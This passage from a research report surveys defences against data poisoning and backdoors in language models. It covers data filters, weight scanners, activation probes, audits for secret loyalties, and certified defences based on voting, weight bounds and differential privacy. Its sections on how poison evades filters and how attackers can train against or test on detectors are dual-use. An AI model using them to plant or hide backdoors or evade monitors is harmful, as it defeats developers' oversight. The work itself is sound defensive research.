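The theorem concerns inferring a trigger rule from examples of triggers. A developer usually has the harder problem of finding out whether there is a backdoor at all, without having seen it in action. Suppose the trigger is a random string of 20 lower-case letters. A few triggered prompts would reveal the rule immediately, so this backdoor is recoverable in the theorem's sense. But there are about 2 × 10²⁸ such strings, so a tester without examples won't find the right one by guessing. For a developer who can only query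 the model, ordinary poisoned data may therefore hide a backdoor nearly as well as the signature construction does, but without a proof. A search might still find the trigger if, for instance, the model reacts weakly to similar strings.

One of Kaneko's experiments did test a defender who had to find examples. The trigger was a set of one to ten strings that all had to appear in the prompt. The defender used an existing method to search the poisoned model for likely triggers, then labelled each candidate by running the model. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than if it had been given the true labels. With three to eight it needed roughly three times as many, and with ten it usually failed within the limit of 10,000. Even this defender had a large advantage. The search looked for inputs that produced the planted reply, so the defender had to know that reply in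 advance, which a developer worried about an unknown secret loyalty would not.

Being able to recognise a trigger also doesn't mean being able to produce one. Anyone who reads the signature-checking component can recognise a valid signature, but only the owner of the signing key can write one. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out poison that teaches a model to check signatures. But such poison seems very unlikely to work, because gradient descent would have to learn the check from examples, and four language models failed to learn a much simpler sum.

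The condition about labels may be the most important gap for language models. It excludes documents that state the rule in words, as well as the optimised inputs mentioned earlier. Such documents are a realistic form of poison, since Hu and colleagues found that prose describing a behaviour planted it more effectively than examples. However, they leave the rule in the training data, where someone could find it. Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has used any of these routes to get cryptographic protection.

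### What stays out of a poisoner's reach

An attacker who controls only the training data can't plant some of the hidden backdoors. In the random-features construction and in that of Bogdanov and colleagues, the backdoor lies in weights that training never updates, so no amount of poisoned data can change them. The attacker has to control the random numbers. If the weights had to come from a public generator, choosing a favourable seed would not be enough, because there is a negligible chance that any of a few billion seeds gives weights that fit a split or direction chosen beforehand.

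Someone who can edit a model's weights can install a backdoor that uses a scrambled circuit or a signature check. No theorem rules out producing one by training on poisoned data, but gradient descent would have to assemble a long, exact computation in which a small error ruins the result, and nothing in the experiments suggests that it can. A developer who relies on poisoned data being unable to produce these backdoors should state that as an assumption, though it is much safer than assuming that nobody has poisoned the data.

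An unsettled case lies between these and the simple backdoors that poison is known to plant. Honest training of a large network gives different weights with every seed, and that variation might hide a planted rule even if the rule is easy to learn and involves no cryptography. Kaneko's theorem doesn't address this case because it assumes that the defender already has examples of the trigger. It is therefore still unknown whether an efficient test can always tell a poisoned network from an honestly trained one, even for an attacker who controls only the training data.

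## Finding planted behaviour in the data or the finished model

A developer who can't vouch for the training data can still try to keep a guarantee by inspecting the data or the finished model. If a filter removed every poisoned item, training would run on honest data and a proof about R(D) would apply. If a scan of the finished model could rule out the planted behaviour, the developer wouldn't need the proof. Both approaches depend on how often the inspection misses poison, which depends a great deal on whether the inspector has the training data, the weights, only query access, or the inputs that arrive while people use the model.

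### Filtering the training data

In February 2026, *Phantom Transfer* tested how well filters work against subtle poison. The poisoned examples answered ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public dataset of about 52,000 instructions, and seemed to teach only brevity. Models trained on them came to favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The team measured this preference by asking 50 questions about the model's favourite things. Models trained on clean data almost never named the target.

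The team tried 11 defences. One removed 10% of the examples at random, for comparison. Two looked for unusual word frequencies, two used a language model as a judge, and one had a language model paraphrase every answer. Four searched for clusters or outliers in numerical summaries of the text, and the last was a classifier trained on real examples of the poison. Some defences used information that no real defender would have. One judge was given the target and a description of how the attack worked, and the classifier's training data included poison for all four targets.

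The word-frequency filters and the judges caught at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples. The versions without inside information flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they did little better than chance. The same two filters caught every example of an older kind of backdoor that inserts an odd word, so they do work against some attacks.

The table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the data that was left.

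| Target | 10% removed at random | Informed judge | Paraphrasing | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

The team calls the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing marginal. That seems too harsh on paraphrasing, which cut the effect by more than half for three of the four targets in this model. The increase for the United Kingdom may be noise, since each figure rests on about 50 answers. Still, a defence that leaves a quarter of the answers slanted can't support a guarantee. Only the classifier eliminated the effect, and it did so only for Stalin. The team also planted a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, and this backdoor survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

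Unlike the gibberish backdoor, this attack depended on the share of poisoned examples. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked about as well as training on 4,000 and 6,000, which is also 40% poison. This fits the earlier account, in which honest data counteract a broad change of attitude but not a rare trigger. The dependence on share also limits who could use the attack. The main experiments used only poisoned data, and the backdoor version of this attack needed a dataset that was half poison. An AI system that writes most of its successor's training data can reach such shares, but a supplier who writes 5% of a fine-tuning set can't.

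The team did not test whether human reviewers would notice anything. Nobody has yet identified which features of the text produce the effect, so an investigator with all the data still wouldn't know what to look for.

Filters do better when the poison openly shows the planted behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, the poisoned conversations encouraged users to commit extreme acts in support of a particular politician. The researchers drew 100 random conversations from each of three training sets and had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was on a scale of 1 to 5. Five of the seven conversations with the top rating were poisoned when poison made up 12.5% of the training set, three of five when it made up 6.25%, and one of three when it made up 3.125%.

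In each sample, the monitor gave the top rating to two harmless conversations. The proportion of alarms that were real fell because there was less poison to find. The samples are tiny, but suppose the pattern held in a dataset of a million conversations, 0.1% of them poisoned. A monitor that caught a third of the poison and flagged 2% of everything else would raise about 20,000 alarms, about 330 of them real. The researchers point out that a single flagged example is enough to start an investigation, but an investigator would have to read about 60 flagged conversations, on average, for each poisoned one.

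### Scanning the weights

People who download a model usually get its weights but not its training data, and an insider might delete the poisoned data after using it. In 2019 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, announced a programme to find backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches that came out of it. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. It is fast and works best on small models when the inspector has similar models for reference, but in large models the traces become too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input that sets off the backdoor. It was arguably more successful, particularly on larger models, but it takes far more computation.

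Reese and colleagues consider finding planted behaviour in today's large language models an unsolved problem, partly because there are so many possible text inputs. They also found "natural trojans", which are faulty shortcuts that a model learns without any sabotage, such as associating cows with grass. Attackers can exploit these as they would a planted trigger, so a scanner that finds one has found a real weakness, but not necessarily one that an attacker planted.

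Microsoft's scanner makes trigger inversion cheaper by getting candidates from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally precede a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. Backdoored models often reproduce training examples this way, and they reproduce poisoned examples more closely than clean ones.
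2. It collects strings that keep recurring in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary questions and scores three effects: whether the model processes the string separately from the question, whether the output becomes more predictable, and whether it departs from the usual answer.
4. It tries the ten best candidates and flags the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

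The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed phrase, and 5 of 6 models with a backdoor that inserts security flaws into code. When it missed a model, it had either failed to isolate the trigger or ranked it too low. It often didn't need the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger could also set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

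The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but 13 is too few to show that false alarms are rare. A scanner that flags one clean model in five would still flag none in about one of every 18 tests of 13 clean models.

The scanner's first three steps need no prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress this of the whole scanner, but the fourth step needs a measure of what counts as a suspicious change. For the fixed-phrase backdoor they measured the similarity between answers, and for the code backdoor they used a tool that counts security flaws. A firm worried about missing penalty clauses would have to design its own measure. According to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), the scanner works best when a trigger leads to one fixed response, and it should be only one part of a wider defence.

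The first step may also fail if the trigger isn't a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have set it off. This tested the scanner's premise rather than the whole scanner, and it used one sampling setting instead of 510.

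*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a larger test of trigger recovery, with about 800 backdoored models. The inspector has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data and no clean version of the model. An accompanying post by Hughes and colleagues gives results for six base models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They include results for a standard prompt search, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to swap in a short string until the model produces the unwanted behaviour. The search recovered the planted trigger in 0% of cases. It did find strings that produced the behaviour, but these were general jailbreaks.

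A method based on curvature (the second derivatives of the model's output) recovered the trigger in 42% of cases. It measures how much a token disrupts the model's reliance on the weights that normally make it refuse. The team expected a planted trigger to disrupt that reliance more sharply than a jailbreak does. Comparing this method with prompt search isn't quite fair to prompt search, which has to build a string from scratch, while the curvature method ranks tokens from a list.

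A simpler method did even better. The team tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This identified the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well, though the team had put the trigger on the list. An inspector who didn't know the trigger could find any single-token one the same way by trying the whole vocabulary, but there are too many possible longer triggers, like the random 20-letter string, to try them all.

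Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is for, because every model has countless habits that resemble backdoors. For example, starting a prompt with "Respond Spanish:" reliably changes a model's behaviour, and nobody objects to that. The argument seems right, and it explains why Microsoft's scanner needs to measure harm in its last step. It also makes it harder to guarantee that a model has no broad secret loyalty, since the developer can't list everything a loyal model might do.

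Many of the poisoned models also had side effects that an inspector could notice. Unrelated tokens jailbroke them more easily, and their scores on a truthfulness test changed by −7.5 to +10 points. But the team describes these backdoors as naive and doubts that anyone would put such models into production.

### Questioning the model

Outside auditors often have neither the data nor the weights. The best evidence on what they can find comes from *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, which gave auditors different amounts of prior information. The audited models encouraged extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but rarely did so unless the user already held extreme views of a particular kind. They did this about 70% of the time when the user held such views, compared with at most 2.5% when the user didn't.

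The researchers tried five ways of questioning the models, including direct questions and writing the start of an answer for the model to complete. None revealed the loyalty to auditors who knew only that models can have secret loyalties, or to auditors who also knew which kind of user set off the behaviour. Auditors who knew the politician's name succeeded in 0–17% of attempts, depending on the method and the model. For models trained on more diluted poison, the highest rate was about 3%. Each figure comes from only 30 responses, so a method that works 10% of the time could have scored zero by chance.

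An automated auditor with complete information drew out the behaviour in 40–50% of conversations. But the smallest model gave similar-looking answers 70% of the time before any loyalty training, so a suspicious answer means little without a comparison. One way to make a comparison is to substitute other politicians' names. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the five methods succeeded 18% of the time with the right name and 4–8% of the time with four other names.

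This suggests a systematic search in which the auditor tries every plausible combination of beneficiary and circumstances. With 100 of each and 20 conversations per combination, the search would take 200,000 conversations. The researchers consider even a moderately broad search prohibitively expensive. A large developer could probably afford this one, so the harder part may be including the right beneficiary and circumstances in the search.

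Such loyalties may also be easier to detect than the failed audits suggest. The models showed the behaviour less reliably in the automated auditor's conversations than in the researchers' own tests, so some audits may have failed because the behaviour never appeared. The same auditor also barely distinguished the models in *Phantom Transfer* from clean ones, even when the planted preference had no trigger.

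### Watching inputs as they arrive

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* distinguishes finding a trigger in advance from noticing when a model is about to misbehave. A monitor that examines each prompt only has to do the second. A developer could then promise to stop the planted behaviour when it appears, without claiming that the model has none.

Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* described a simple monitor of this kind in 2024, for the models from the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. While a model processes text, it produces long lists of internal numbers called activations. The researchers recorded the activations for the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by "no" and then by "yes", and subtracted one list from the other to get a direction. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activations pointed in that direction before the model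 wrote anything.

This probe separated prompts that would set off the backdoor from harmless ones with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random harmless one more than 99% of the time. The researchers built it without any examples of the trigger or the bad behaviour. In the discussion under *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, they report that when they added a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, its answers were no better than chance at showing when it was about to write flawed code.

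These models may, however, have been unusually easy to catch. The best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%, and directions based on simple factual questions reached 98.7%. Almost any sensible probe would have worked, because the difference between triggered and other coding prompts dominated the activations. Anthropic acknowledges that this difference may have been so prominent because of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. A few hundred poisoned documents in a large corpus might leave a much weaker signal.

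*LLM Forensics* (2026) also reports almost perfect separation, in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. The researchers planted these triggers too. They found that the internal features that best detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour, so switching those features off might not stop it.

### What an alarm or a clean scan is worth

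Suppose one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and a scanner flags 90% of poisoned models and 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are poisoned, and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models, about 8%, are poisoned.

A clean result is more reassuring, but its value is limited. The scanner passes 98,901 clean models and 10 poisoned ones, so the risk for a model that passes is about one in 10,000. The scan has reduced the risk tenfold. In general, it multiplies the odds that a model is poisoned by

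(1 − detection rate) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

which here is 0.1/0.99. The false-alarm rate hardly matters to this result. At Microsoft's measured detection rate of 88%, a clean scan reduces the odds about eightfold if there are no false alarms and about sevenfold if a fifth of clean models set off an alarm. False alarms matter much more to the person who has to investigate them. If a fifth of clean models set off an alarm, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be real.

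A second scanner helps only if it misses different models from the first. If their errors were independent, a model passing both would lower the risk to about one in 100,000. But scanners that both look for memorised, fixed triggers will tend to miss the same backdoors.

The starting figure of one in 1,000 is also invented. Nobody knows the real figure because there are no confirmed attacks on commercial models to count, and a scan can only adjust the figure the developer assumes.

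For a live monitor, real cases are even rarer. If one prompt in a million contains a trigger, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 10,000 false alarms for each prompt that contains one. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers, and a developer can't work out how many from an AUROC of 99% alone.

### Attackers who know about the detector

Microsoft's detection rate is an average over 41 models that the researchers chose. A guarantee depends on the lowest detection rate across all attacks within the attacker's budget, because the attacker decides which attack to use. The average can be high even if that minimum is zero.

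The arithmetic above changes quickly when some attackers adapt. Suppose half of them can always evade the scanner, and it still catches 90% of the others. It then detects only 45% of poisoned models, although a test on known attacks would still show a detection rate of 90%. At the 45% rate, a clean scan lowers the risk from one in 1,000 to about one in 1,800.

Attackers can also experiment by building trial models and running a published scanner on them. If each trial model had an independent 12% chance of passing, an attacker who built 20 would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one that passed. This exaggerates what an outsider could achieve, because poison that the scanner misses in a trial model might be detected in the developer's model. The developer's model is larger than any the outsider could train, and the outsider doesn't know its unpoisoned data or random seed.

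Attackers who control training don't have this difficulty, because they can train the model against the detector. One commenter on the probe experiments suggested penalising the signal that the probe uses. Hughes and colleagues similarly trained some of their models to have the same activations on poisoned examples as clean models do. The cryptographic proofs show that an attacker with this much control can plant some backdoors that escape every efficient test.

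Attackers who control only the training data can't train the model directly against a detector, so measured detection rates may hold up better against outsiders than against insiders. This is a guess. *Phantom Transfer* shows that poisoned data can defeat filters on the data, but none of the experiments described here tested whether it can also defeat Microsoft's scanner or the probes. A developer could learn more by paying a skilled team to try to beat the detector through the training data alone. If the team failed, that would be better evidence for the detector than a high score on known backdoors, though a team with more time or a better idea might still succeed.

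## Guarantees that allow for poisoned data

A certificate is a proof that no k changes to the training data could alter the model or its answers by more than a stated amount. It therefore covers attacks of that size that a detector might miss because its designers never tried them. The proof is about R_k(D) itself, so it doesn't need the honest-data premise, but it does need a correct value of k and often requires the developer to train in an unusual way. So far these proofs have given useful results for small models and for fine-tuning. None of the methods described here gives a useful bound against an attacker who can place 250 documents in the pretraining data of a large language model.

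### Bounding the reachable weights

Sosnin and colleagues run ordinary training and, alongside it, keep a lower and an upper limit for every weight. The two limits start out equal, because the attacker can't change the starting weights. Each training step then has four parts:

1. The program computes the network's output on each row of the batch as a range, using the limits on the weights instead of single values.
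2. It works backwards from these outputs to a range for each row's gradient.
3. It allows for k replaced rows. To find the highest possible total gradient on a weight, it drops the k rows with the smallest upper limits and adds k times the largest gradient that training permits. It finds the lowest total in the same way.
4. It divides by the batch size and moves the limits.

If the average gradient on a weight must lie between g_L and g_U, the last part is

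θ_L → θ_L − ηg_U and θ_U → θ_U − ηg_L

The third part works only if the developer clips gradients, which means reducing any gradient larger than a fixed limit to that limit. Without clipping, one extreme row could change a weight by any amount.

When training ends, the limits contain every set of weights that an attacker within the budget could have produced. The program can then compute the range of scores the model might give to a particular input. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget could have changed that prediction.

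The proof holds for one seed and one order of the data. It covers an attacker who knows both, and an attacker who watches the weights during training and adapts, as a user who rates a chatbot's answers might try to do. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (Bose, Lessard and colleagues, 2025) bounds the damage from adaptive attackers by a different method, and uses the bound to choose training settings that give up some performance for robustness.

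According to *Abstract Gradient Training*, the calculation typically adds less than twice the running time of ordinary training, but the limits can be far too wide. For example, suppose the earlier model, which estimates an average with a single weight θ, is trained on 1,000 honest numbers, all 0, and θ also starts at 0. Every step uses all the rows, the step size is 0.1, and the developer clips gradients at 1. An attacker who replaces five rows can push θ to about 0.005 in either direction, so the true range is about 0.01 wide. The calculated range is 0.016 wide after 10 steps and 0.44 wide after 40. In training, a high θ produces a gradient that pulls it back down, but the method doesn't track which gradient belongs to which value of θ, so it lowers the bottom of the range using the gradient from the top.

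This is why the successful cases involve small networks, large batches and short training runs. On household electricity data, the error bound for a network with one hidden layer of 50 units stayed informative even when the attacker could slightly alter all 10,000 rows in a batch. On retinal scans, Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned only the last layer of a small classifier, using 6,000 scans per batch. The guaranteed accuracy fell to that of the model before fine-tuning when the attacker could mislabel about 600 scans per batch.

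Six hundred is more than 250, but those attackers could only switch labels between two classes, and the proof assumed that the frozen layers were clean. An attacker who writes whole documents has much more freedom. The limits also tend to widen exponentially with the depth of the network, and they are especially loose when a model chooses among many outputs. A language model has dozens of layers and chooses among perhaps 100,000 tokens at every position.

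Exact calculation removes the looseness but takes far longer. *Abstract Gradient Training* compares the methods on a model with 10 weights, 128 training rows and one flipped label. The interval method took two seconds and gave the weights' ranges a combined width of 340. Encoding the whole training run as a single optimisation problem cut the width to 15 but took 54 minutes. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* adds the test predictions to the same problem. With a linear model and 100 training rows, the solver could prove which attack was worst within an hour only when fewer than six labels were flipped. On datasets this small, the looser methods could not guarantee any accuracy.

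### Training many models and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) combines the answers of many models instead of following the weights. A hash function turns the content of each training item into a number, which assigns the item to one of m groups. The developer trains a separate model on each group. At test time, the output is the models' most common answer.

An added item enters exactly one group, so it can affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, that a single poisoned item gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. Moving a vote from the leading answer to the runner-up cuts the lead by two, so k added items can't change the winner if the lead exceeds 2k. An item's group must depend only on the item's own content, because otherwise adding one item might move others to different groups. Each model's training must also be repeatable,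 so Levine and Feizi sort the items and fix the random seeds. The proof holds even if the attacker knows all of this.

To survive 250 added documents, an answer needs a lead of more than 500 votes, which requires at least 501 models even if they all agree. The minimum rises to 626 models if 90% of them agree and the rest share one alternative, and to 1,251 if only 70% agree. Altering a document counts as removing one and adding another, which can affect two models, so an answer needs a lead of more than 1,000 votes to survive 250 altered documents.

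The method gives stronger guarantees when each model can learn from less data. Levine and Feizi proved that, for at least half of the test images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the prediction would stay the same even if more than 500 images were inserted into the training data. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are much harder to learn, the figure was nine. *Abstract Gradient Training* compares its intervals with a vote of 3,000 models on digits with flipped labels. The vote took about 20 hours to set up and the intervals took a few seconds, but the vote gave the stronger guarantee at every poisoning budget tested.

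Better ways of dividing the data may help somewhat. In *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), each item goes to several models in a planned pattern, which improves the guarantee. But *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if a learner needs at least n clean examples to get an answer right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/n poisoned examples among N. If the conjecture is true, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible, provided that the individual models learn from as little data as possible. Further progress would then have to come mainly from models that need less data to learn.

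The vote can also protect against triggers, because the developer can count the votes on the exact prompt received, including any trigger. A large enough lead shows that training without the poison would have led to the same answer. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this still assumes the trigger wouldn't also cause models trained without poison to answer wrongly. The developer checks one prompt at a time, so they can refuse to act on an answer with a narrow lead but can't promise before release that every future prompt will produce a large one.

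In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) include the trigger in the attacker's budget. Their method averages the answers of models trained on random samples of the data, with random noise added to the features, labels and test input. Poison can shift this average only as far as it shifts the distribution of the noisy datasets. Their proof can combine limits on the number of altered rows, the size of the changes to features and labels, and the size of the trigger. However, it doesn't cover attackers who add rows, and a limit on how far each feature moves makes more sense for pixels than for documents.

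### What a vote would mean for a language model

Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens. Dividing them among 501 models would give each about 30 billion, which suits a model with 1.5 billion parameters under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. Under the same rule, a single model trained on the whole corpus would have 750 billion parameters. Training the 501 small models would take only about a five-hundredth of the computation, and producing a token with all of them would take about as much as producing one with the large model. The developer could therefore afford the hardware but would lose ability, because a vote among small models can correct occasional mistakes but can't supply knowledge or skills that none of them has.

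A much smaller group of models might work in practice. Suppose a developer trains five, and a secret key in the hash function stops an attacker from choosing which model gets each document. Each model would then get about 50 of the 250 poisoned documents, and 100 were too few in the gibberish experiments. This is only a prediction from those experiments, because the proof for five models covers only two added documents. Another kind of poison might need fewer documents per model.

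Text also complicates voting in a way that image labels don't, because two models may give the same advice in different words and so split the vote. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish two guarantees. An answer is stable if no permitted poison can change any of its tokens, and valid if no permitted poison can turn it into a specified harmful answer.

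Suppose 501 models vote on the first token of a reply, with 300 for "Sorry", 200 for "I" and one for "Sure". The lead is 100, so the first token is stable against 49 added documents. But an attacker who wants "Sure" has to overtake both of the others. The attacker changes the fewest votes by taking them from "Sorry" until it is level with "I", and then from both in turn, which requires changing at least 166 votes. A developer who cares only about preventing "Sure" can therefore guarantee that against 165 added documents, more than three times as many.

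Ghitu and Wicker applied this to an agent that chooses which tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 groups of 100 and trained a separate small add-on to the same 1-billion-parameter model on each group. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, and the guarantee also applies to the wrong choices. Running the models in turn on one graphics processor increased the response time from 0.3 seconds to 150, though running them in parallel could remove the delay.

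The guarantee covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 models started from the same pretrained weights, so a backdoor planted in pretraining could make them all vote for the same wrong answer. The wide lead would then be a result of the backdoor. This defence suits a developer who worries about annotators and data suppliers, but it doesn't protect against poisoned web pages in the pretraining data.

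Longer answers are harder to protect. Ghitu and Wicker also trained groups of 20 models on people's preferences between answers. With nine changes to the data, the basic vote could guarantee the first token for only 10–46% of prompts, depending on the base model, and the guaranteed part of an answer averaged less than one token. Blocking a particular harmful continuation was easier. The vote could rule out the harmful text for an average of its first 20–25 tokens against one change to the data, and its first eight or nine against nine changes.

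They also bound how many of 100 prompts a single poisoned dataset can affect. For at least 93% of the prompts, an attacker limited to nine changes could not force the first harmful token. This bound is suited to guarantees about the rate of harm, but an attacker who cares about only one prompt can use every change to target it.

In an actual attack that poisoned 10% of the preference data, voting cut the attack's highest success rate from 48.9% to 5.7%. No certificate applied, because that much poison can reach every group, so voting may help against much more poison than the proofs cover.

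### Limiting the influence of any one document

Differentially private training ensures that no single item can change the probability of any outcome by much. The usual method clips each item's gradient, adds up the clipped gradients for a batch, and adds random noise to the sum before updating the weights. The noise makes any single item's contribution hard to detect.

If training satisfies the strict form of differential privacy and honest data produce an unsafe model with probability p, then making k changes to the data raises that probability to at most e^(kε)p. This holds for any definition of "unsafe", including having a secret loyalty that no test could find. The bound covers the whole model, whereas a vote protects one answer at a time.

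For k = 250, the usefulness of the bound depends on ε. If ε is 0.01 per document, the factor is e^2.5, or about 12, so a risk of one in a trillion becomes at most 12 in a trillion. If ε is 1, the factor is e^250, a number with 109 digits. The bound on a one-in-a-trillion risk then exceeds 100% at 28 documents, so it is useless at 250.

Practical methods satisfy only an approximate version, which adds a small allowance δ. One change can raise a probability p to at most e^ε p + δ. A second change multiplies both terms by e^ε and adds another δ. After k changes the probability is at most

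e^(kε) p + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

With k = 250 and ε = 0.01, the second term is about 1,113δ. If δ is one in ten billion, this adds a risk of about one in nine million. That is roughly 9,000 times the 12-in-a-trillion risk from the first term, so a developer who quotes only ε could badly underestimate the risk.

The bound also holds only if the attacker chooses the poison without knowing the noise. Someone who controls the random numbers can remove the protection entirely, so differential privacy works better against outsiders than against insiders.

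### How private are current language models?

Google's VaultGemma has 1 billion parameters and was the largest open-weight language model trained from scratch with differential privacy at its release. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) reports ε of at most 2.0 and δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. These values apply to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to a whole document.

Suppose honest training has a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing an unsafe model. With VaultGemma's values, the formula gives a maximum risk of about 0.9% after 10 changed sequences and 48% after 12. At 13, the bound exceeds 100%. The 250 documents in the gibberish experiments would fill about 410 sequences. Keeping the factor at 12 for that many sequences would require an ε of about 0.006, more than 300 times smaller than VaultGemma's.

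Even one of those documents might be too many. Each is about 1,680 tokens long, so it occupies at least two sequences. The developers say their sampling can include the same document up to seven times, and the privacy guarantee counts the copies separately. Seven copies would occupy at least 14 sequences, which exceeds the limit. This calculation also assumes that adding a document doesn't change how the rest of the text is packed.

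Part of the problem is how the guarantee is calculated. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) uses a fuller description of the training noise than a single pair of ε and δ. For private training on small images, this gave higher certified accuracy under poisoning than an earlier analysis of the same method. A better calculation might raise VaultGemma's limit somewhat, but probably not from 12 sequences to 410.

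VaultGemma may also resist poison much better than its guarantee implies. Its developers gave it the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorised continuations, while every earlier Gemma model had memorised some. This suggests that individual sequences left little trace, but it doesn't test the effect of 250 documents that all demonstrate the same rule. Privacy training suppresses what a model would learn from only one sequence but keeps what it learns from many, so an attacker could try to preserve the poison's effect by spreading it across many sequences.

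Privacy also lowers a model's quality. VaultGemma answered 11% of questions correctly on a trivia test, compared with 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size. Its developers compare its overall usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of text the two models wrote. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 50.4%. The models differ in other ways, so privacy may not explain the whole gap. A stricter guarantee would probably widen the gap unless the developer also used much more data and computation.

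### Making the budget smaller

If proofs work only for a small k, a developer can try to reduce the attacker's real budget to that size. Several controls help, but none proves that the data is harmless.

A signed record of the training data contains a cryptographic fingerprint of each file, signed by whoever approved the file. It proves that the file hasn't changed since that approval. Any poison that was already in the file remains, and someone could still steal or misuse the signing key.

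Provenance checks, which trace an item to its source, can stop an outsider from passing off a fake file as a trusted supplier's, but they can't stop the supplier from writing poison. For synthetic data, even a perfect check might prove only that the suspect AI system wrote the text. Because an attacker might design poison for a half-trained model, Forethought suggests that developers trace and vet any data generated during training before adding it.

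Separation of duties means that nobody can both add data and approve it. This stops a lone insider from bypassing review, but two insiders can collude, and a senior executive may be able to override the rule. Reviewers may also fail to recognise poison, as the language-model judges did in *Phantom Transfer*. A quota doesn't depend on their judgement. If software accepts no more than 200 examples from any annotator, k for one annotator is 200 even if every example looks innocent. The developer also has to make sure that nobody is posing as several annotators.

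Proof-of-training-data protocols, such as the replay method described earlier, can catch an insider who adds undeclared data, but they do not detect poison in the declared data. They also support the other guarantees, because a guarantee based on voting or noise does not hold if someone who controls the training code skips the data split or leaves out the noise. The tamper-proof data record in Forethought's Plan A would supply much of the evidence these protocols need.

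Provenance records can also let k count corrupt suppliers instead of poisoned examples. Suppose 100 suppliers each provide 1,000 fine-tuning examples, and the developer trains a separate model on each supplier's examples and has the models vote. A corrupt supplier then controls one vote, whether it poisons ten examples or all 1,000. Five corrupt suppliers can't change an answer that leads by more than ten votes. The source labels have to be correct, because an attacker who can get examples credited to other suppliers gains more votes.

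The developer could confine an AI system's output to one model in the same way. But if that system wrote a third of the data, the other models would have to train without that third. And if many suppliers used the same chatbot to write their examples without disclosing it, a flaw in the chatbot could corrupt the votes of all the models trained on those examples.

The table compares the protection that these methods have achieved so far. The privacy row assumes an honest risk of one in a trillion.

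| Method | Attacker covered | Budget reached | Scale reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals around the weights (Sosnin and colleagues) | Data-only, may know the seed | About 600 wrong labels per batch of 6,000 | Last layer of a small image classifier |
| Exact optimisation (*Exact Certification*) | Data-only, may know the seed | Fewer than 6 flipped labels | Linear model, 100 rows |
| Vote on images (Levine and Feizi) | Data-only, may know the seeds | Over 500 added digits or 9 added photographs, for half of test images | Small image classifiers |
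| Vote on tool calls (Ghitu and Wicker) | Someone who can change only fine-tuning data | Attack needs at least 249 of 50,000 examples for the median request | 500 add-ons to a 1-billion-parameter model |
| Differential privacy (Sinha and colleagues) | Data-only, doesn't know the noise | At most 12 sequences of 1,024 tokens | 1-billion-parameter model, all of pretraining |
| Replaying the training record (Liu and Sharma) | Insider who adds undeclared data | No limit on poison in the declared data | Language models of up to 2 billion parameters |
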